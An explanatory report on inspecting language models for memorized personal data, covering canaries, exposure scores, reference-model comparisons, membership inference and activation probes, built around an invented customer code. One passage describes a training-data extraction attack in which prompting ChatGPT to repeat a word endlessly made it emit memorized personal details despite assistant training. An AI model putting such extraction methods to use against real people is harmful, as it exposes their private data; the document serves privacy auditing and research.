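# Inspecting a neural network's internals to detect stored personal data

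## What it means for a trained network to store personal data

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, which contain personal data such as names with phone numbers, email signatures, home addresses and account codes. The model can reproduce only a small part of its training text, but that part sometimes includes personal data, and a stranger who types the right words may see it. Inspecting a network for stored personal data means examining its internals, as well as its outputs, to find out whether it retains a particular record, meaning one item of personal data about one person. The inspector may be the developer, an outside auditor, a regulator's expert or a researcher.

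A network's internals consist of two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which determine how the network computes; a large model has billions of them. The network computes the activations as it processes an input, and they differ from one input to the next. Neither kind is text, so it isn't obvious how a network could store a phone number.

### From text to next-token probabilities

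Most current language models are transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe component by component. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the network reads this vector and adds something to it:

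new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes how much the current position should draw on each earlier one, mixes their vectors in those proportions and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the current position's stream. In the text "The customer code of Ada Renner is", attention can carry information about the name to the position of "is", where the model predicts what follows.

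The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has an input vector k and an output vector v, both made of weights. The neuron compares the stream x with k, passes the result through a nonlinear function g, and adds v to the stream in proportion:

MLP(x) = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … , where nᵢ = g(x · kᵢ)

People often interpret k in this formula as a key that detects a pattern and v as the value the neuron writes when the pattern occurs. This is one reason people looking for a stored record often start with MLP neurons, although the formula does not imply that each neuron stores only one fact.

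After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model then picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or samples one according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because every head and MLP adds its output to the stream, an inspector can split a token's score into the direct contributions of each component.

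### The record of Ada Renner

Suppose a company trains a model on its correspondence, and one letter contains the sentence "The customer code of Ada Renner is 593027." The person and the code are invented, and for simplicity each digit is one token. After training, the model's files contain neither that sentence nor a table with a row for Renner. Searching the weights for the digits would find nothing useful.

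Training on the letter changed the network's weights. For each batch of text, the training algorithm computes how to adjust each weight slightly so that the actual next tokens become more probable, then makes those adjustments. When the batch includes the letter, the adjustments raise the probability of 5 after "Renner is", of 9 after "Renner is 5", and so on. Training on all the other letters adjusts the same weights.

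The trace therefore shows up in probabilities. The probability of the whole code is the product of the probabilities of its digits, each given the text before it. A model that had learned only that codes have six random digits would give each digit a probability of 1/10 and the whole code one in a million. If the letter has raised each digit's probability to 0.9, the model produces the code 53% of the time. At 0.3 per digit, it produces the code about once in 1,400 attempts, which is 729 times the chance rate but still so rare that a casual tester would probably never see it.

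In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) ran a real version of this experiment on an older type of network. They added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a model of about 600,000 weights, too small to memorise the news. Given "My social security number is 078-", the model completed the rest of the number. In another run they planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" and ranked its probability against those of the other numbers they could have planted. It came first, about fifteen times as probable as the runner-up, 281265117, which differs from it by one digit. The other leading candidates were also close variants. Training had therefore made a whole group of similar numbers more probable, with the planted number the most probable of all, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a stored copy is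 either present or absent. A canary is a record that researchers plant in this way to measure whether a model retains it.

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that a transformer's ability to retain text word for word is closely tied to its general ability to model language. In the study, a control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in sequences that a comparable model had memorized, which suggests that those tokens came from general language ability. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also describes a mechanism spread across the model, with the strongest training signal in the MLP layers. It found that other training data keep eroding some of these memories in the lowest layers, so the affected text stays memorized only if training repeats it often. Whether such weights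 "contain" the data in a legal sense is disputed.

### Memorization, guessing and copying

Memorization is the retention of a particular training record beyond what general patterns would let the model predict. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists more than half a dozen definitions, some of which require exact reproduction while others accept a close paraphrase. Counterfactual memorization, the definition closest to the one given here, measures how much the model's predictions would change if the record had been missing from the training data. Retraining a large model once per record takes far too much compute, so researchers usually test which records the model will complete instead.

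A model can complete a prompt with correct personal data without having stored that data. If a prompt lists the codes 593025 and 593026, a model may well continue with 593027 without ever having read about Ada Renner. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each email address or phone number already appeared in the prompt, dividing the length of the longest string common to both by the length of the target. In the largest of their three models, with 13 billion weights, that share averaged 0.85 for the phone numbers the model completed correctly and 0.18 for the rest. Many of the correct completions followed a fax number that differed from the target in a digit or two. When the researchers counted only prompts that overlapped little with the target, successes fell to nearly zero in all 32 languages they tested.

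That result gives reason to doubt earlier counts. For example, *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that the Pythia models often repeat email addresses when given the original prefix. They repeat phone numbers much less often, at a rate that does not correlate with model size. Some of those repetitions may be completions that the prefix made easy. But Luo and colleagues examined only the outputs of three models, so they have not shown that the weights of other models are free of personal data. The word "recall" is best kept for cases where a model produces or favours a record because it memorized it, rather than guessing it or copying it from the prompt.

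A model can also copy data that was never in its weights. Many chatbots keep notes on earlier conversations or search a company database before they answer. The software pastes what it finds into the prompt, and attention copies it into the reply. If Ada Renner's code appears this way, the place to find and delete it is the database. This report does not cover such stores.

Memorized data also differ in who can get them out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, give two definitions:

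- A string is *discoverable* if the model produces it when given the exact text that preceded it in the training data.
- A string is *extractable* if somebody without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it.

Ada Renner's customer code is discoverable if the network outputs 593027 when prompted with "The customer code of Ada Renner is". It is extractable if an outsider who has never seen the letter can get the code from the network.

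Some extractable strings are not discoverable. Nasr and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo, a model with 6 billion weights, with random scraps of Wikipedia and generated several hundred billion tokens. The output included 1,799 of the 5,010 discoverable strings in their comparison, plus 618 that the original prefix had failed to produce. The researchers suspect that the prefix failed because of greedy decoding, which picks only the most probable token at each step. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) also identifies samples that a model produces only when other material, such as a retrieved document, comes before the prefix. A test with the original prefix is still the natural place to start for an inspector who has the training data, but it can miss some stored strings and count others that outsiders are unlikely to extract.

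### Membership, recall and location

An inspector who asks whether a model "has" Ada Renner's code may mean any of three things:

1. **Membership:** was the record in the training data?
2. **Recall:** can the model produce or favour the record because it memorized it?
3. **Location:** which parts of the network does that recall depend on?

If a model really recalls a text, the text was in its training data, but a text can be in the training data without the model being able to recall it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) stress this second point in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, since the models they tested yielded no distinctive text from many books that were certainly in the training data.

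Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, show that there can be fairly good evidence that a text was in the training set even when it is practically impossible to extract. They trained a model on about 7 million web texts, along with 128 reference models on different random selections, and compared them to score how likely each text was to have been in the first model's training set. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 had been. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and computed the probability that it would generate the next 50. Even for the easiest of the 713, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of generating those tokens.

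A model can also reproduce a sequence word for word without having trained on an exact copy of it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected sequences that a model completed word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments remained in the training data, and some sequences, such as counting, were predictable. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

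Several findings are possible for Ada Renner. The letter may have been in the training data, but the model gives 593027 no more probability than any other code, so it shows no recall. Or the company removes the letter and retrains, and the model still completes the code because an old invoice reads "Renner, A. (593027)". In that case the code was in the training data but the letter was not, so whether the record was a member depends on what counts as the record. Or the model recalls the code, but the code's probability hardly changes when the inspector switches off the twenty neurons that seem most responsible. The inspector then knows that the model recalls the code but not where it is stored. Confidence about one of these questions does not justify the same confidence about the others.

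### What access to the inside adds

White-box access means access to a model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. Its smallest benefit is precision. Cooper and colleagues run the model once to compute the exact probability of a 50-token passage, rather than sampling thousands of replies and counting how often the passage appears. Some services also reveal token probabilities to outsiders, so this advantage is a matter of degree.

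A bigger advantage is that the inspector does not have to rely on a chatbot's usual responses. When Nasr and colleagues prompted ChatGPT with random text in 2023, it emitted almost no training data. Then they asked it to repeat a single word forever. After a few hundred repetitions it began producing other text, and with $200 worth of queries they recovered more than 10,000 training examples, including personal details of dozens of people. Training the model to behave like an assistant had hidden the data without removing it. Someone with the weights can measure the probability of the string 593027 after any text, without first having to find a prompt that gets around this training.

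White-box access also allows experiments on the network itself. *Uncovering Latent Memories* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2024) studied sequences that appeared only once in a model's training. Some seemed forgotten at one point in training but came back later, even though the model had not been trained on them again. The researchers added random noise to the weights of the earlier version many times and kept the best result for each sequence. These results were about as close to the original text as the later version's output. An ordinary output test of the earlier version would have found nothing. Because trying many random changes and keeping the best will sometimes succeed by chance, the same search must also be run on text the model never memorized, as a control.

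Locating stored data also requires access to the model's internals. Outputs can show that a model favours 593027, but to learn which neurons or layers this preference depends on, an inspector has to read the activations or change something inside the model and see how the number's probability changes.

All of this is inspection from outside, by a person with tools. People sometimes call it introspecting the network, but in current research "introspection" usually means a model's report on its own internal states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets four conditions for such a report. It must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a change in the state would change the report. The influence must run inside the model, not through text the model has already written. And the report must arise from a representation of the state itself.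 *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models' self-reports are often inaccurate, and that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer merely because training taught it the phrase. If a user asks a chatbot whether it has stored Ada Renner's code and it answers no, that answer would count as evidence about the weights only if somebody had shown that it changes when the stored trace does.

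## Choosing the records to look for and the comparisons to make

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 2% to 593027 after "The customer code of Ada Renner is". That is 20,000 times the chance rate for a random six-digit code, but it doesn't by itself show that the model has stored her code. The company may issue codes in sequence, the prompt may contain a similar number, or the model may produce this code after any customer's name. To rule out these explanations, an inspector needs test records with a known history and suitable values to compare them with, and should choose both before examining the network.

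### Four kinds of test record

| Test record | What the inspector can establish | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Planted canary | How strongly this training run retains a record of this form | None, if the value belongs to nobody |
| Random identifier already in the data | Whether the model favours a string from the training data over equivalent strings | Low for file hashes, higher for wallet addresses |
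| Invented person | Whether the model links several details to one name | None, if no detail matches a real person |
| Real record | Whether the model retains this person's data | The test files become another copy of the data |

Canaries give the most control, because whoever plants one picks its value at random and decides how many copies enter the training data. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) points out that developers can also inspect synthetic canaries freely without compromising users' privacy. However, it is difficult to apply the results to other records. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in data for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. In some runs, the input part of each example already contained the code that the model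 had to write, so the models learned to copy it. After 64 repetitions, a model with 20 billion weights typically ranked the true code little better than a random one when the researchers hid it from the prompt. When they also blanked out the code in the training input, 16 repetitions were enough for the true code to rank first of 10,000 in the median case.

A code's rank also depended on when it appeared in training and which other canaries were present. In a smaller model, moving eight repetitions from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median code from about 1,000th place to about 90th. In a model that reads screenshots, codes that appeared only once rose from roughly 1,160th to 160th among 20,000 candidates when the researchers added other canaries with more repetitions. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) also reports interference between canaries, which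 in its setting weakens audits based on a single training run. A canary that stands in for Ada Renner's code should therefore be a random code, stated once in a letter that closely resembles hers and gives no other hint of the code. That letter should have as many copies as a real customer's letter would.

Planting a canary requires access before training, which an outside auditor seldom has. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses random strings that already occur in training data, such as file hashes, shortened links and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Because the rule that generates such a string is public, an inspector can generate as many new ones as needed and check whether the model favours the original. These strings are fairly common. The Pile, a public training collection, has 293 of them in its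 validation and test portions, which make up about 0.2% of the collection. Ada Renner's code would also qualify if the company draws its codes at random. If it numbers customers in order of registration, newly drawn codes would be a poor comparison, since the model may have learned which ranges are in use. Results for long hashes are also weak evidence about phone numbers.

Some researchers invent people to use as test records. *ProfileFoundry* (2026) supplies synthetic people whose identifiers, relationships, employers and addresses are consistent with one another, which would let an inspector test whether a model links a detail to the right person. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives each invented person a "favorite number" because most models refuse requests for identifiers such as social security numbers, and a refusal would hide what the model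 retains.

Finding out whether the model retains Ada Renner's own code requires the real record rather than any of these substitutes, and that record usually has to come from the company that holds it. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* tested models on 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The largest model completed 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest 2.7%. A list like this is itself personal data, and each test copies it into more prompts and logs. The company can reduce the risk of exposure by running the tests itself and giving the inspector only the scores, but the inspector then has to trust the company's list.

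### Exposure

Carlini and colleagues measure retention by rank. The inspector lists every value the record could have had, orders the values by the probability the model gives them, and finds the position of the true one:

exposure = log₂(number of candidate values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

A six-digit code has 1,000,000 possible values, so if 593027 ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000 its exposure is about 10 bits, at rank 500,000 it is 1 bit, and in last place it is 0. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses needed by an attacker who tries the codes in the model's order. At rank 1,000 the attacker needs 1,000 guesses, whereas someone without the model would need half a million on average.

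Ranking all million codes is feasible. With one token per digit, each run of the model gives the probabilities of all ten possible next digits, so the inspector needs one run for every possible beginning of the code, from no digits to five, or 111,111 runs. For longer values, an inspector can sample candidates and estimate the exposure as −log₂ of the share that are at least as probable as the true value. This works badly for the most exposed records, because if none of 1,000 sampled codes is at least as probable as the true one, the inspector can conclude only that the exposure is probably about 10 bits or more. Carlini and colleagues estimate higher exposures by fitting a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolating. In their random-number experiment, the curve closely matched the scores of all one billion candidates.

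A model may not output a value even if the value has high exposure. In that experiment, the top-ranked number began with 2, but the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have produced the wrong first digit.

The list of candidates also affects the result. Suppose all the company's codes begin with 59. A model that has learned this, but nothing about Ada Renner, will rank 593027 among the top 10,000 codes, which gives an exposure of at least 6.6 bits. The inspector should therefore rank 593027 only against the 10,000 codes that begin with 59. This lowers the maximum exposure to 13.3 bits, but makes a high value much harder to explain without recall.

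Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google feature that completes sentences in emails and was trained partly on the emails of millions of users. They planted phrases containing random words among more than a billion training sequences, repeating each phrase between 1 and 10,000 times. The rarest phrases had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 copies raised a phrase's exposure to only about 10 bits, far too little for the researchers' extraction methods to recover it.

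### Why a high probability does not show recall

Any good model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues use this example to explain why they compare a canary only with alternatives of the same form.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, make the same point with Bayes' rule. For a prefix p and a continuation s,

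P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

The probability of s after p can be high because s is common everywhere, as "John Doe" is, or because s is linked specifically to p. Only the second suggests recall. To separate the two, the researchers divide P(s | p) by P(s), which they estimate by averaging the probability of s after 5,000 random passages from the training data. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that an ordinary extraction test would label memorized failed this stricter test. Many of the failures were names of politicians, celebrities and countries, so private records probably fail less often.

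For a customer code, it is better to compare the same sentence with different customers' names than to use random passages. Most random passages don't call for a number, so the average probability of 593027 across them would be tiny and the ratio enormous, even if the model had retained nothing. If the model gives 593027 a probability of 12% after Ada Renner's name and 10% after other customers' names, the code is probably a common example from the company's manuals. If it gives 12% after her name and one in a million after the others, the model links the code specifically to her.

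Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much ordinary predictability contributes to apparent extraction. They gave a 32-billion-weight model 50 tokens from a Wikipedia entry and checked whether it completed the next 10 exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of passages written after training ended. Memorization is therefore not needed to explain about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A six-digit random code is shorter than either continuation but much harder to guess than ten tokens of an encyclopedia, so its length alone doesn't make it poor evidence.

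A low probability can still be evidence that a model memorized a passage. Cooper and colleagues compared books in a model's training data with later books by the same authors. No original 50-token passage in the later books exceeded a threshold probability, which ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ depending on the pair. A passage from a training book could exceed that threshold by several orders of magnitude and still be too improbable for anyone to extract by sampling.

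### Target reference advantage

The most direct comparison for Ada Renner's code would be with the same model trained without her letter. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, approximate this with two models. They split the training records at random into two halves, so that each record's sensitive data falls in only one of them, and train one model on each half in the same way. The model trained on the half with Ada Renner's letter is the target, and the other is the reference. The target reference advantage (TRA) of a token is the difference between their log-probabilities:

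TRA = ln p(token, target) − ln p(token, reference)

The TRA of a record is the average over its tokens. With invented probabilities for a company whose codes all begin with 59, the calculation looks like this:

| Digit | Target | Reference | TRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.79 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.79 |

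Both models have learned from other letters how codes begin, so they give the first two digits the same probability. Across all the digits, the natural log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities averages 1.19. The target model gives the whole code a probability of 11.7% and the reference model gives it 0.009%, a ratio of 1,296.

Averaged over many random splits, TRA equals counterfactual memorization, the difference that including the record makes. It needs two models instead of the hundreds that direct estimates require, but a single pair gives a noisy estimate. It can also miss memorization of duplicated data. If an old invoice with Ada Renner's code lands in the other half, both models may learn the code, which shrinks the difference between them. The result also describes two models trained for the test, so an auditor who receives a finished model has to use another reference,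 such as the model before fine-tuning. That reference might give the first two digits a probability of 0.1 as well, and the company's numbering scheme would then look like memorized data.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used TRA to study which secrets fine-tuned models retain. In one experiment, a small share of the training examples contained a random four-digit number that could not be predicted from the rest of the text. When that share was 1%, the model retained the numbers far more strongly than when it trained on those examples alone. The other 99% kept improving the model's overall score on held-out data, so training continued, and each further pass repeated the secrets. A good overall score is therefore no evidence that a model has not retained one customer's code.

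### Hints in the prompt and guesses

A hint in the prompt raises the probability of the right answer in both the target and the reference, so much of its effect cancels when the two are compared. Without a suitable reference, the inspector has to look for hints directly. Luo and colleagues found that correct completions of phone numbers almost disappeared when the prompt shared few digits with the target number. They also gave models a person's name and asked for the email address. About 80% of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign nearly always resembled the name. When a person's name is normally written in a non-Latin script, the models succeeded only if the prompt gave it in Latin letters. The few phone numbers they recovered this way were all in Russian prompts, and the digits already appeared in the email address.

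The most informative comparison used personal data that was not in the training set. The probability of the right answer rose with the overlap between prompt and target in almost the same way for these records as for training records. A high probability after a strong hint is therefore weak evidence that a record was in the training set. Luo and colleagues also removed all information about the target and asked for lists of phone numbers. Their largest model still leaked some, generating 2,074 numbers that matched real ones, though the researchers consider the rate of 0.28% negligible and some of the matches may be due to chance.

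Their study covers models trained on general web text, and its conclusion does not apply to fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on student essays containing real names, addresses and phone numbers. They began each test prompt after the last earlier mention of the value being tested, so that the models could not copy it from the prompt. The models still favoured the data they had trained on.

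A hint doesn't rule out recall, either. If the prompt contains 593025 and the model answers 593027, it may have guessed the code, recalled it or combined the two, and the inspector can't tell which without removing the hint. The inspector can also test for copying by replacing the value. When Schwarzschild and colleagues put a different code in the prompt, models trained with visible codes reproduced the replacement every time in a banking task and 91% of the time with screenshots, which showed that they were copying from the prompt.

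Models can also guess text other than numbers that resemble each other. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier took passages from the Pythia models' training data whose last 32 tokens a model reproduces exactly when given the first 32. They labelled a passage a guess if it continued a counting or repeating pattern, or if its two halves shared enough wording to score at least 0.5 on a standard measure of overlap. They labelled the rest recall. Then they trained small image-recognition networks to identify the labels from the attention weights, which are the attention heads' mixing proportions.

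Of the 54 classification schemes the researchers tried, the division into guessed, recalled and not memorized worked best. Its least recognizable class had an F1 score of 89.0%, compared with 64.7% for an earlier scheme with four classes (F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms). The labels come from the text alone, so this result suggests that guessed and recalled passages also differ in how the network processes them. The researchers conclude that a significant share of extractable text is guessed, although they studied only Pythia models and did not alter the attention weights to test their explanation. They also doubt that models memorize text after only a few repetitions. Their doubt may be justified for training on large web collections, but in Schwarzschild and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, four repetitions were sometimes enough.

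Ustaomeroglu and colleagues deliberately produced both guessing and recall. They invented job applicants and used an unstated rule to derive each applicant's portal number from six details in the applicant's file. With an easy rule, the model learned to work out the numbers and memorized almost none of them. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model instead tied each number to the applicant's name and identifier. A correct portal number looks the same in both cases, so the researchers removed the file from the prompt before testing recall.

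### The comparison set

For Ada Renner's code, the inspector needs four things to compare:

- **Members:** her letter and other letters that were certainly in the training data.
- **Matched non-members:** letters of the same kind that the company set aside at random before training.
- **Decoys:** codes that were not in the training data, each placed in her sentence instead of 593027.
- **A reference model:** one trained on similar data without her letter or, failing that, a model that has not been trained on the company's correspondence at all.

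The non-members determine how high a score must be before it counts as evidence. Cooper and colleagues compute

p = (1 + number of non-members that score at least as high) / (1 + number of non-members)

If 4 of 999 non-members score at least as high as Ada Renner's record, p is 0.005. With only 19 non-members, p can never fall below 0.05, however strongly the model has memorized her code. Each p-value covers only one record, so an inspector who tests 10,000 records and flags every p of 0.005 or less should expect about 50 false alarms even if the model has memorized none of them. A record that fails the test may still be stored in the weights, because another prompt could extract it.

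These comparisons depend on how closely the members (text used in training) match the non-members. Rossi and colleagues warn against using text from before a cutoff date as members and text from after it as non-members, because topics and wording change over time and a test may detect a text's date instead of whether the model memorized it. Cooper and colleagues divided their Wikipedia passages this way and acknowledge that their matching is a best effort. The problem is worse with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations, because a probe can learn any difference between the two groups. Randomly choosing which of the company's letters to train on avoids this problem.

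Non-members may also contain training data. One of the later novels in Cooper and colleagues' comparison quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had ample opportunity to memorize, so they removed such quotations before setting the threshold. Similarly, if a held-out business letter quotes a letter from the training data, it raises the threshold and may hide real recall.

To test the value alone, a decoy replaces it and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare each true value with up to 63 others of the same type from the same collection, which limits exposure to 6 bits. For Ada Renner's code, it would be better to generate decoys by the company's own rule and remove any that occur in the training data, because the network may also have memorized another customer's code. Experiments that change the network will also need random controls,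 which make the same change to randomly chosen parts.

The untrained model serves as a baseline. Small groups of records differ by chance, so a test can appear to separate members from non-members even when no memorization is possible. If the test separates the groups equally well in a model trained on neither, the difference lies in the records themselves, and the inspector has to choose better non-members before reading any activations.

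## Reading activations to tell recall from ordinary prediction

If a model gives 593027 a high probability after Ada Renner's name, an inspector can't tell from the probability alone whether the model recalled the code or guessed it. The model's activations may differ between the two cases, and an inspector with white-box access can record them while the model processes the sentence containing her name. The usual tool is a probe, a classifier that estimates from these activations whether the model is recalling the text.

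### Building a probe

Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives a detailed early account of the procedure, using Pythia 1B, a model with one billion weights and public training data:

1. Collect text that the model has memorized. Slonski tried speeches, Bible passages, licences, song lyrics and similar texts, and kept 100 passages that the model predicted with very high confidence.
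2. Match each passage with a similar one that the model has not memorized, such as another speech of the same style and length. With random text as the comparison, a classifier could simply learn to recognise speeches.
3. Label the tokens. Slonski left out the parts of a passage that the model had not memorized and took at most 100 tokens from each. This gave 10,000 tokens, half of them memorized.
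4. Run the model on every passage, record the activations at each token, and rank the neurons by how well they separate the two groups.
5. Train a classifier. Slonski first used one well-separating neuron to label more text automatically, running about 400 million tokens through the model and keeping one million of each kind.
6. Test the classifier on text that played no part in the earlier steps, preferably including kinds of text that are new to it.

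For the ranking, Slonski used Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here M₁ and M₂ are the neuron's average activations in the two groups, s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens. Suppose a neuron averages 2.4 on 5,000 memorized tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.6. On 5,000 other tokens, it averages 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Because the groups are the same size, s² is the average of 0.36 and 0.64, or 0.5. That makes s about 0.71 and d about 1.98.

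Slonski counts a d of 1 or more as an effective separation, but this is a low bar for a detector. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between their averages classifies 69% of tokens correctly at a d of 1 and 84% at a d of 2. Reaching 99% requires a d of about 4.7.

A neuron can also have a high d by chance. Pythia 1B has 131,072 MLP neurons. If an inspector compared 20 memorized letters with 20 others, using one average activation per letter, about 400 neurons would reach a d of 1 in either direction by chance. With 100 passages in each group, practically none would. An inspector with few letters therefore has to check the chosen neuron on letters not used to choose it.

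### What the 99.9% measures

In Slonski's study, the best single neuron, in the layer 10 MLP, distinguished memorized from non-memorized tokens with 99% accuracy. The trained probes reached 99.9% and were already very accurate at layer 3.

The 99.9% figure is the rate at which the probes agree with another part of the model, because Slonski labelled the two million tokens with neuron 1857 in the MLP of layer 10. This agreement isn't trivial, since a probe on layer 3 has no access to layer 10. But Slonski points out that a probe could partly have learned to recognise the source of the text, because the memorized tokens came mostly from sources such as books, speeches and licences, and the others came from anywhere. Accuracy stayed near 100% on hand-picked pairs of texts of the same kind, which largely rules out this explanation for famous texts.

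It is less clear how much the probe reveals beyond the output loss. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Slonski selected the memorized passages by the model's confidence, so a simple threshold on the loss would probably have separated them well too. One activation in the residual stream, number 1668, had a correlation of about −0.7 with the model's confidence at layer 13. To avoid choosing an activation like that as the labeller, Slonski added repeated text, factual knowledge and predictable patterns to the non-memorized group. This precaution is the best reason to think that the probe measures more than confidence.

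Slonski also examined 1,000 sequences that the probe flagged even though their average loss was above 2. In 79% of them, only a few tokens had a high loss. Typically the model had memorized a template, such as a standard web page, but not the name or other details that varied between copies. Another 18% were disclaimers and phrases like "Click here to", which Slonski did not consider truly memorized. The memorized templates are a serious problem for a privacy inspection, because a business letter is also a template with a name and a code filled in. The probe could flag Ada Renner's letter as memorized even if the model is no more likely than chance to produce her code.

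As a remedy, Slonski trained a further probe to predict a graded label for memorized tokens:

label = (1 − min(loss, 2) / 2)²

A digit with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 and a label of 0.90. At a probability of 0.6 the label is 0.55, and at 0.1 it is 0. With the new probe, the average score of wrongly flagged tokens fell from 0.91 to 0.27, while that of correctly flagged tokens fell only from 0.94 to 0.82. However, the probe partly predicts the loss, which an inspector can compute exactly without a probe.

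Other text in the prompt also affects the probe's score. When Slonski put five memorized speeches in front of one that the model had not memorized, the score for the first 20 tokens of the new speech rose from 0.2 to 52 at layer 9 and from 0 to 25 at the last layer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model's predictions hardly changed. A memorized letterhead above Ada Renner's code might raise the score at the code in the same way. Copies of the target text lower the score. With five exact copies of a memorized speech in the prompt, the memorization score at the last layer fell from 98.6 to 40.8, while the score from a second probe, trained to detect repetition, rose from 2.5 to 100. The inspector should therefore make sure the code appears nowhere else in the prompt.

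Slonski also subtracted the probes' directions from the model's activations. This raised the loss on memorized passages to the level of non-memorized ones and barely changed the loss on the latter. A search algorithm had tuned the strength of the subtraction to produce this result, so the same search on random directions would be needed to show how much of the effect depends on the probes.

### From famous texts to personal data

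A famous speech appears many times in a large training collection, while Ada Renner's letter appears perhaps once. The procedure also suits prose better than identifiers. When the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, Slonski keeps only the last one, because the network predicts the rest of a word by a different mechanism. Email addresses and phone numbers usually consist of many tokens, so this rule would discard most of those tokens, and probably five of the six digits in Ada Renner's code. The automatic labelling also requires a run of at least ten tokens, which is longer than the code. Slonski says that the method mainly detects word-for-word memorization and that the probes may need adjusting for other models.

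Recent studies of personal data have focused on what models generate. Luo and colleagues measured this, as did *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), which examined models fine-tuned on sensitive text such as health records. Personal data appeared in the inputs but not in the answers the models learned to write. The study gave each model the true text before a personal detail, and in a stronger version also the detail's first character, then checked whether the model supplied the rest. Such results show which records a probe should detect, but they don't indicate that a probe would reach 99% on them.

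The company could find out by planting canaries, which are random codes inserted into letters like Ada Renner's, then training on half of the letters and holding back the rest. The labels would come from the training record instead of the model's confidence or one of its neurons. A probe trained on some of the canaries could be tested on the others at the exact position of each code's digits.

### What other internal signals add to the loss

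Most other researchers who study internal signals try to detect whether an example was in the training data. They usually report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member of the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Reading the internals may add little to tests that use only a model's outputs. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) argues that the optimal test depends mainly on the loss, so output tests are nearly as effective as white-box tests. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), existing white-box tests do worse than the best output tests when only very few false alarms are acceptable. However, the best output tests rely on reference models, and building good ones requires knowing how the target was trained. An inspector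 without that knowledge may still gain something from the activations.

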